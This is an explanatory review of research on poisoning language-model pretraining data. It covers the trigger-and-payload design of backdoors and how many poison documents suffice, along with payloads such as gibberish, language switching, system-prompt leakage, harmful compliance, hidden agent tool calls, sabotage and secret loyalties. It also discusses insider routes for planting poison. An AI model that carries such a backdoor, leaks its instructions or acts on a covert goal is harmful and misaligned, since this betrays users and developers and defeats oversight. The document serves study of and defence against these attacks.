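# Which behaviors pretraining poisoning can install, from gibberish output to covert goals

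## What pretraining poisoning is and how its success is measured

Pretraining poisoning means planting documents in the text a language model first learns from, to make the finished model do something its developer did not intend. This text contains billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of it comes from the public web, and developers can read only a tiny fraction of it, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to plant documents. Researchers have used the method to make models print gibberish, leak their instructions, prefer one brand to another and run harmful commands. They know much less about whether it could install subtler behavior, such as the quiet favoritism that someone inside an AI company might want.

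### Training stages and the way in

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token of a text, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Many developers follow this with mid-training, a smaller phase of the same training on selected high-quality or synthetic text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses software tools. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample conversations, followed by preference training, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning often comes last. The model attempts tasks, and an automatic check or another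 model scores the attempts.

Poison introduced during pretraining has to survive all later training to affect the finished model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on about 150,000 examples, gave them preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. Only the web text contained poison. They left out mid-training, and note that nobody yet knows whether poison persists differently through that phase.

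A planted document can also be lost before training starts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these losses for comments under web pages, using simulated comments to avoid disturbing real sites. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had a comment section. About 72% of the simulated comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would survive on about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 surviving pages would have to try about 190,000. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, this removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

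An attacker can also poison training data more directly, by editing Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshots. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way if limits on editing speed and IP address bans did not interfere.

Most experiments skip these obstacles and put the poison straight into the training data. The stage at which they add it affects how well the results generalize. Pretraining a model from scratch on a poisoned corpus gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, so some researchers use continued pretraining, in which they resume next-token training on an existing model with poison in the mix. Others add poison only during fine-tuning. A fine-tuning experiment can show that a model can learn a behavior, but it is weaker evidence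 that a few documents, scattered through a huge corpus and followed by months of other training, would teach it that behavior.

### Triggers, payloads and untriggered changes

Suppose someone wants an assistant to end its answer with a certain pancake recipe whenever a user mentions a copper teapot. The words "copper teapot" are the trigger, the input feature that activates the behavior. The recipe is the payload, the behavior that the trigger activates. Together they make a backdoor. The model answers a question about train times normally, but adds the recipe if the question also mentions a copper teapot. If the model instead recommended pancakes to everyone who asked about breakfast, that would be an untriggered change of behavior rather than a backdoor.

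In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) built three backdoors and one untriggered change. Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger, but the backdoor works only when someone or something supplies that trigger. An untriggered change affects every user who raises the relevant subject, so testers who raise it can see the change too.

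A pancake recipe that the poisoned model repeats whatever the user asks is a fixed payload. A pancake joke tailored to each conversation would be a context-dependent payload, because the model would have to write a new one each time.

### Poison count and poison rate

Researchers state the amount of poison in two ways. The poison count is the absolute number of poison documents or samples that the model sees, and the poison rate is the share of all training tokens that is poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus. A hundred did not install the backdoor, but 250 did. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the smallest successful dose was

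$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ poison tokens}$$

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016%. The smallest had 600 million parameters and trained on about 12 billion tokens, so 250 documents made up 0.0035%, about 22 times the share. They installed a gibberish backdoor in both models.

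If success depended on the rate, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.1%. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, that means a billion tokens of poison, or nearly 600,000 documents of the length above, and a corpus ten times larger would require ten times as many. If success depends on the count, an attacker needs no more documents for a larger corpus and has more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up, but they tested only a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data.

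Document counts from different studies are not directly comparable because documents differ in length. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents making up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens per document. That is ten times as many documents as in the example above, but only a fifth more poison tokens. The simulated comments of Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, so 250 pages with one comment each would contain fewer than 10,000 words of poison. They took the figure of 250 from experiments with much longer documents, so 190,000 attempts may well be too few for the same backdoor.

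### Measures of success

For gibberish, the usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the model gave the average token a 1% chance. Souly and colleagues sampled text from each poisoned model with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger increased average perplexity. They treat an increase above 50 as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues used a separate, unpoisoned model to compute the perplexity of each response, counted responses above 100 as gibberish, and reported the percentage that were gibberish. The two measures can't be converted into each other.

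In a third sense, "poisoning" means general damage to a model, with no trigger involved. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after part of its training data is corrupted. They found that the relative increase in perplexity follows a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$, roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ varies with model size and training time. The poison rate is the natural variable for this kind of damage, so the result does not conflict with backdoors requiring a fixed number of poisoned documents.

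For most other payloads, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. This rate means little on its own, because a model that produced the payload after every prompt would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore add two checks for their language-switching backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger to which the model responds normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger.

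The measure of success depends on the behavior. When the attack aims to make the model repeat the user's prompt, Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the prompt reappears in order in the response, and take the best of ten responses. For slanted beliefs, they compare the probabilities the model gives to two prepared sentences, each favoring a different brand. The attack succeeds if the sentence favoring the attacker's chosen brand is more likely, even if the model would write neither in practice.

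Pass@k needs the most care. It counts a prompt as a success if at least one of $k$ sampled answers contains the payload. If each answer has the same independent chance $p$ of containing it, all $k$ answers miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $k = 32$, a 7% chance per answer gives a Pass@32 of about 90%, so Pass@k can be high even when $p$ is low. Hu and colleagues report both Pass@k and Pass@1, the average chance per answer. The table gives their results after the last training stage, for a poison rate of 0.1% and documents that state the backdoor rule in ordinary prose. The last column is the formula applied to their Pass@1.

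| Model size and trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32, measured | Pass@32, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary file path | 50.9% | 92.7% | almost 100% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, ordinary file path | 10.9% | 51.9% | 97.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44.1% |

The measured values fall well below what the formula predicts because $p$ is not constant. Some prompts trigger the payload often and others hardly ever, and results also differ across the three training runs behind each average. Hu and colleagues argue that Pass@32 is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a command that has to run only once, but an attacker who wanted to bias most of an assistant's advice would care about Pass@1.

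### Behaviors in order of complexity

The order below goes by how much the model has to work out for itself when the moment comes.

1. Fixed output, such as gibberish or a set string. The model must learn to link one input feature to one kind of output, and can ignore the rest of the input.
2. A shift of style or language. It must change the manner of its text while still continuing sensibly from what came before.
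3. Output copied from the input. It must find the right stretch of text in front of it and reproduce it, whatever the text is.
4. Compliance with harmful requests. It must learn an exception to the refusals that post-training will teach later, and then write a coherent answer to a request it has not seen.
5. Slanted belief. It must hold a preference or a false claim firmly enough to express it across many wordings of the question, usually without a trigger.
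6. Agent action. It must issue a working command at the right moment, in a format that it may first meet in post-training.
7. Context-dependent sabotage. It must understand each task well enough to spoil it, and to spoil it in a way that a reviewer would miss.
8. A lasting goal. It must acquire an aim that calls for different acts in different situations, including situations that no poison document describes and some in which the best act is to do nothing.

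Nobody has shown that behaviors later in this list need more poison. Hu and colleagues say their results don't cover commands that adapt to the system or code flaws tailored to each project, because their payload was a fixed string. Behaviors at the top of the list also have the most evidence because they are easier to measure. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly because they could measure both during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant.

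### Outsiders and insiders

Most of these studies assume that the attacker is an outsider. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker can add documents up to a set budget but does not control their position in the corpus, does not know the model's design and cannot influence post-training. Carlini and colleagues assume a "relatively unskilled" attacker with few resources.

The main difficulty for an insider, meaning a person with authorized access to a developer's training data or pipeline, is staying undetected, because access logs, colleagues and routine tests could all expose the attack. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the outsider's method as "spray and pray", whereas an insider can read the filters, write documents that pass them and reach private post-training data. An insider could presumably also add far more than 250 documents, or save them for mid-training,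 where the corpus is smaller. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They list foreign recruits, ideologues and employees with a grievance as possible culprits, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls.

Gibberish would serve almost none of these people, because it achieves nothing beyond disruption and is conspicuous the first time it appears. A switch of language is no more useful. Copied prompts could expose confidential instructions, and a compliance backdoor would give its owner a model without safeguards, although some insiders already have access to one. Slanted advice is more attractive, since a small bias adds up over millions of conversations. Banerjee and Aarne think that broad political bias is easy to detect by repeated questioning. A preference for one supplier in one kind of contract might be harder to find. An agent could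 run a command that gives the attacker access to other people's machines. Subtle sabotage would let an insider damage chosen projects in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. A lasting goal, in the form of a secret loyalty to a person or organization, would keep working in situations the insider never foresaw. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that pretraining poison can install a sophisticated secret loyalty, because doing so may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

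## Gibberish, fixed strings and language switching

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments with gibberish, the simplest payload on the list. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published them in October 2025. They tested whether poisoning gets harder as models grow. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Zhang and colleagues had trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results could not show which effect is stronger when the training data grows with the model.

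### The experiment with 72 models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the text. Each poison document began like an ordinary one and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To vary the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. With three doses of poison and three random seeds for each of the eight combinations of model size and data, they trained 72 models.

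Each model was tested on 300 passages. One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor at any model size. With 250, every model had a working backdoor by the end of training. The trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200, over four times the threshold for success.

The table covers the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of training text. The last three columns are approximate because they are based on the curves in Anthropic's post about the study. The number of documents seen is 250 times the share of training completed.

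| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Training completed when perplexity starts to rise | Poison documents seen by then | Perplexity increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

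The smallest model reacted last and least, despite having the highest poison rate. If the rate decided success, the 13-billion-parameter model would have been by far the hardest to poison. With 500 documents, the differences between models mostly disappeared. All four began to change after roughly 100 to 125 documents and finished with increases between about 355 and 460.

The curves also help explain the failure at 100 documents, since those runs ended at about the point where the backdoor started to form in the others. The true minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250 documents, but nobody trained a model on 150 or 200. A model partway through a 250-document run is not quite the same as a model at the end of a run with fewer, because developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, as training goes on.

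The runs with half and twice the text are the most direct test of dilution. At 600 million parameters, perplexity jumped after about 150 to 250 poison documents whatever the amount of clean text, and at 2 billion it jumped after about 100 to 200. So a fourfold change in clean data made little difference. But fourfold is a fairly narrow range, and the study did not repeat the test at 7 or 13 billion parameters. The results for the large models fit equally well with clean text having no effect on the backdoor or having a small effect that the larger model's faster learning cancels out. Souly and colleagues do not rule out the second explanation.

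The choice matters because many developers train on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. The full training run for OLMo 7B, an open model whose recipe Zhang and colleagues followed, used about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. If clean text weakens poison a little, the effect should show up in small models with very long training runs, but this study included none.

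All 72 models were also base models, which had only been pretrained. The experiment therefore shows how many documents install the backdoor, but not how many would be needed for it to keep working once the model has been trained into an assistant. Anthropic's post also says "it's still unclear if this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors". It adds that earlier research found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

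### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German, this time by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers released saved copies from many points in training, along with the state of the training algorithm, so other researchers can resume a run almost exactly where it stood. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and added poison samples to the data. A batch is the set of samples the algorithm processes before each adjustment of the weights, in this case 1,024. The poison samples were English passages that turned into German for a stretch after the trigger.

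In the main comparison, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 1 to about 51 poison samples per batch. The resumed runs were short, though the paper gives their length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Models that had seen the same number of poison samples switched language about equally often, even when one had seen many times more clean text. This matches the gibberish result for a different payload and model family, although here the poison was confined to a short stretch of training instead of being spread over a whole run.

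The researchers then varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth). The spacing between poisoned batches hardly mattered, but models needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

Souly and colleagues suggest that, for the attack to succeed, a model has to go through a certain number of successive gradient steps (adjustments to its weights) that include poison. The training algorithm averages over each batch before adjusting the weights, so 500 poison samples in one batch contribute to a single adjustment. Spread over 500 batches, they contribute to 500 adjustments, each starting from the weights the last one left. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they expect it to matter little for real attacks,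 because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized corpus would rarely share a batch.

The hypothesis affects how to read the largest numbers in the study. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poison. All three switched language reliably after four batches. Four batches contain 4,096 samples, about 16 times the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. That ratio may overstate how much more poison language switching needs, because packing all the poison into four batches is about the least efficient arrangement if the hypothesis is right. Nobody has scattered language-switching documents through a full pretraining run to find out how many are needed.

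In the same experiment, the amount of earlier clean training differed fourfold between the copies but had no visible effect on how fast the model learned the backdoor. For this comparison, the researchers held the learning rate at its lowest value. With the original learning rates, the attack took roughly the same number of batches, but the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

They also searched for a formula linking the attack success rate to the amount of poison, and for the Pythia experiments arrived at

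$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

The paper defines $\beta$ as the number of poison samples, but the values only make sense if $\beta$ counts fully poisoned batches. The formula then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four, in line with the experiment. It does not include the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is better read as a summary of these runs than as a law.

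Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German switch through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-answer pairs. With all three, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poison samples. According to the formula fitted to these results, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise the number of poison samples needed by only about five. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests instead, success also depended mainly on the number of poison samples.

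The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poison samples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means constant as the clean data grows, with the rest of the training recipe held fixed. Two developers with different recipes could need quite different amounts of poison for the same backdoor.

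### How clean training wears the switch down

To see how long the language switching lasts, Souly and colleagues poisoned the halfway checkpoint of Pythia in three ways until it switched language almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to say which poisoning method has the longest-lasting effect because they compared only three cases.

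They also trained the latest copy on five poisoned batches and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps of Pythia's original schedule. The success rate decayed roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and was still well above zero at the end. This model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a similar-looking but wrong trigger, which might reveal the backdoor. These errors disappeared quickly once clean training resumed. Early poison therefore leaves a more precise but weaker backdoor than late poison. An outsider whose documents land at random positions in training gets a mix of early and late poison. An insider who can choose the position has to trade precision against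 strength, and there is not enough data yet to say which position is best.

Post-training weakened the backdoor much more. Souly and colleagues built a small "simulated alignment" dataset in which users asked questions in German and the assistant answered in English. It was meant to imitate safety training, which teaches a model to give benign answers to requests that might draw out bad ones. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 of these examples almost eliminated the backdoor, whether or not the model had first been through ordinary instruction training. For the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

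None of these examples needed to contain the trigger, which is encouraging for developers, but they did target the payload directly. A developer who doesn't know that a model might switch into German would have no reason to train against it. The test is most informative about payloads that post-training opposes anyway, and less informative about a fixed slogan or an odd turn of phrase that no safety dataset is likely to include.

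### Gibberish that survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that a gibberish behavior installed in pretraining can survive post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. Their poison documents were chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The chats used the formats of other companies' models, since a real attacker would not know which format the developer would use in post-training.

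At a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished models answered with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned models. The researchers then lowered the rate tenfold at a time to find the smallest dose that lasted:

| Poison rate | Poison tokens out of 100 billion | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
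| 0.01% | 10 million | similar, across all model sizes |
| 0.001% | 1 million | clearly effective |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | below the level at which the attack clearly works |

These doses fit surprisingly well with those of Souly and colleagues when both are measured in tokens. The 100 documents that failed in Souly and colleagues' study contained 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that worked contained 420,000. In both studies, the attack failed or was doubtful below about 170,000 tokens and worked from somewhere under a million. The agreement may be partly luck, because Zhang and colleagues used a different style of document and a different measure, and they tested after post-training, when an attack probably needs more poison. Still, the agreement makes it plausible that a few hundred long documents, or a larger number of short ones, could leave a gibberish backdoor in a finished chatbot. Nobody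 has run that exact experiment, because Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models.

The smallest model, with 604 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 166 tokens per parameter, which is eight times the Chinchilla ratio. The backdoor survived in it at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, so long training does not by itself remove this backdoor. However, that rate amounted to 10 million poisoned tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the same study trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter. A large model with both long training and very few poisoned tokens remains untested.

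It isn't clear why gibberish survived post-training when the German switch did not, since every clean conversation in post-training shows an assistant making sense and might be expected to train against gibberish too. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the result. The gibberish was planted in documents that already looked like conversations, which may have tied it more closely to the assistant's later role. The language switch was planted in ordinary prose, and the clean data that removed it consisted entirely of German prompts answered in English. A fair comparison would use the same document style, pretraining and post-training for both payloads.

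Neither study used reinforcement learning on these backdoors, so evidence about this last stage of post-training has to come from other payloads. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners might place such a trigger on their pages to stop chatbots from using the text.

### Fixed responses that appear nowhere in the training data

In the experiments described so far, someone who found the poison documents could see the payload in them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that the payload does not have to appear in the documents. Its method was designed to let dataset owners prove that a company had trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and plants documents that contain neither string but make a model trained on them more likely to complete the prompt with the response.

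The team pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 5 to 20 billion tokens. They measured success with top-20 accuracy, the share of tokens in the secret response that appear among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. A model trained without the poison would score about 0.04% by chance. In one set of experiments with five-token responses and a poison rate of 0.003%, the smallest model scored 20%, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%. For the largest model, the probability of a result that good without the poison was below $10^{-55}$.

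That is overwhelming evidence that the poison left a trace, which is what a dataset owner needs. It is a weaker result for an attacker, because a token can be among the 20 most probable and still never appear in the model's output. Top-20 accuracy therefore overstates how often the model would write the response.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters. Starting from the 360-million-parameter model with 5 billion tokens, they doubled the clean data twice and kept the amount of poison the same. Accuracy was 25% with 5 billion tokens, 25% with 10 billion and 20% with 20 billion. They conclude that the "critical mass" of poison is around 120,000 tokens, although the rates and corpus sizes they list give 150,000. The result independently supports the view that poisoning depends on a fixed amount of poison, with a payload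 quite unlike gibberish. However, it comes from a single model size and a small test, and the numbers are noisy. The 5-billion-token setting scored 25% here, but a matching setting scored 80% elsewhere in the paper.

The response also survived further training on a billion tokens of clean text. Bouaziz and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but the text resembled the pretraining data, so it was more like continued pretraining than the training that turns a model into an assistant. They leave survival through post-training to future work. The planted passages were easy to spot because a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. If they got past such a filter, however, searching the corpus for the payload would find nothing.

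### Later tests of the fixed count

Nobody appears to have repeated the 72-model experiment at a larger scale. The closest tests from 2026 used fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. They support the claim that the number of poisoned samples matters, but make it look less likely that the same number works in every setting.

The broadest of them, *SilentCall* (2026), tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poison examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the payload appeared on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poison examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poison examples, but showed no steady trend with the poison rate.

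So the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was roughly ten times the 50 to 90 samples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for German. The more complicated payload might explain the difference, but so might the models, training settings and definitions of success, which also differed between the two experiments. In the German experiment, the learning rate alone changed the number of samples needed more than fourfold. In *SilentCall*, clean data also helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models produced the payload on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

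Model size seems to matter more when the amount of training data stays fixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, fine-tuning each by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. With five poison examples, the attack worked 96% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, and 25% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. This fits the slow start of the 600-million-parameter model in the gibberish experiment, and it strengthens the suspicion that the constant number of poison examples comes partly from two effects that cancel. If so, making a model larger without adding data would make it easier to poison.

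The result that is hardest to explain with a simple rule comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it contained another name or no name.

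Here, clean data strengthened the backdoor. Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of steps on the poison alone produced no German. A simple shortage of poison does not explain it either, because 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave a German rate of at most 4%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 59% with 30% poison and was zero when the data was all clean or all poison.

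Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poison examples, so those examples alone don't determine which one should trigger German. The model tends to associate German with the task. Clean number lists without the name rule out the task as the trigger, leaving the name as the only difference. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poison examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

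Pretraining corpora probably already supply that comparison, at least for poison that resembles ordinary web text, because nearly every other document lacks the trigger. It is unknown whether more clean text strengthens a backdoor during pretraining, and the curves for gibberish show no sign that it does. The result also means that if someone checks a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it alone and sees nothing unusual, the same documents could still install a backdoor once they are mixed into the full corpus.

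## Repeating the prompt and complying with harmful requests

Repeating a prompt and complying with a harmful request both depend on what the user has written. Zhang and colleagues used the same dose of poisoned data to plant both behaviors in the same family of models during pretraining, but only prompt repetition survived post-training.

### The models and their training

As with gibberish, Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They used OLMo's designs for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models and created their own for the other three sizes. The text came from Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo, and amounted to about 5% of OLMo's full training run. They trained a separate set of models for each attack so that the behaviors could not interfere with one another.

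In post-training, the researchers first fine-tuned the models for helpfulness on conversations from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset. For safety, they added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Some of these preferred answers are unsafe, so the researchers removed those with an automatic classifier. They then did preference training on the same two datasets. An attack counted as persistent if the poisoned models still behaved measurably differently from unpoisoned ones after both fine-tuning and preference training.

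The short pretraining left all the models weak. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size. On the harder of two sets of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 25%, about the same as random guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues consider the drop in performance small enough for their models to stand in for fully trained ones. That assumption is more plausible for copying a prompt than for answering a difficult request.

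### Copying the prompt

Companies that build products on a language model often put private instructions, called a system prompt, in front of each conversation. A backdoor that makes the model repeat its context would expose those instructions. In the poison documents for this attack, a user's message ended with the trigger and the assistant repeated the message word for word. The test prompts came from a different dataset, so the model could not repeat them correctly just by memorizing the poison documents.

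The score for a prompt $p$ and a response $r$ is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{LCS}(p, r)}{|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. $\text{LCS}(p, r)$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of prompt tokens that appear in the response in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. If 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt reappear in order, the leakage is 80%. Common words shared with the prompt can also raise the score of a long response, so the score means little without a baseline.

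As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues gave unpoisoned models a prompt that earlier researchers had handcrafted to make a model reveal its instructions. The backdoor leaked slightly less than this prompt at 604 million parameters, but more in models with over a billion. In those larger models, its success also grew faster as the attacker sampled more answers per prompt. In one published sample, a 7-billion-parameter model that had completed post-training reproduced a long task description exactly, then added unrelated commentary.

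Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up patterns like this backdoor more readily. As model size increased, the trigger went from slightly less effective than the handcrafted request to clearly more effective. Larger models may also copy more accurately, but that would help both methods, so the change suggests that they learned the link between trigger and copying more firmly. However, all five sizes trained on the same amount of text. Larger models would normally train on more clean data, which could weaken the backdoor.

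The experiment doesn't show how few documents would be enough, because Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for gibberish. The dose of 100 million tokens is about 240 times the 420,000 that installed gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that copying would be harder to filter out, because its poison documents are ordinary English rather than conspicuous random characters.

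Fine-tuning can produce a more precise version of the same behavior. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, fine-tuned small open models to reveal their system prompt once the input reached a certain length, with no trigger word. The poison examples used only ten common system prompts, but the backdoored models also revealed prompts they had never seen, often even when these were random strings of characters. The rate of exact reproduction for realistic prompts rose from 15% at four tokens below the chosen length to 100% at three tokens above it.

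When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model further on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the success rate dropped to about 40%. They also report that 90 poison samples are enough for a reliable backdoor, but that figure comes from a simpler attack that made models misclassify text, so it doesn't show how many samples prompt leakage requires. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they assumed that the attacker knew the format of the fine-tuning data.

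The output of copying changes with the input, but the rule is always the same. Ordinary documents are full of repeated names, quotations and headings, so a language model probably learns to copy even without poisoned data. The poison then only has to link that skill to a trigger, which may be why this attack worked in models that could barely answer science questions.

### The pretraining attack that failed

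Zhang and colleagues planted chats in which a user made a harmful request, followed by a trigger, and the assistant gave a harmful answer. The attack was meant to make the finished model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They tested this on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, and used a safety classifier to count unsafe answers. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the unpoisoned ones.

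The trigger still often made the answers incoherent. When asked for a hateful speech, one 7-billion-parameter model began as if to comply, then repeated a meaningless phrase. Given a request about getting a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally, the unpoisoned model declined in fluent but muddled English, while the poisoned model wrote broken sentences that hinted at compliance. A classifier for harmful content may well label such text safe. So the attacker gained nothing useful, but post-training had not removed all of the poison's effects.

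This payload is also hard to study because researchers cannot measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue harmful text with more harmful text, whether or not it sees a trigger. Compliance becomes unusual only after safety training. Souly and colleagues therefore left harmful compliance out of their pretraining experiments, and this payload has no equivalent of their 250-document count.

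### Overwritten, or never learned?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor may have failed because safety training overwrote it or because the models were too weak to learn it.

Their design made overwriting likely because they took the poison's harmful requests from HH-RLHF, the dataset they also used for safety training. The models therefore went on to practice safe replies to very similar requests. Fine-tuning experiments show that this kind of training can disable a backdoor that a model has clearly learned. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a compliance backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by altering some of the 4,500 refusals in a set of 24,500 examples. The backdoor worked, but clean preference training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF deactivated it.

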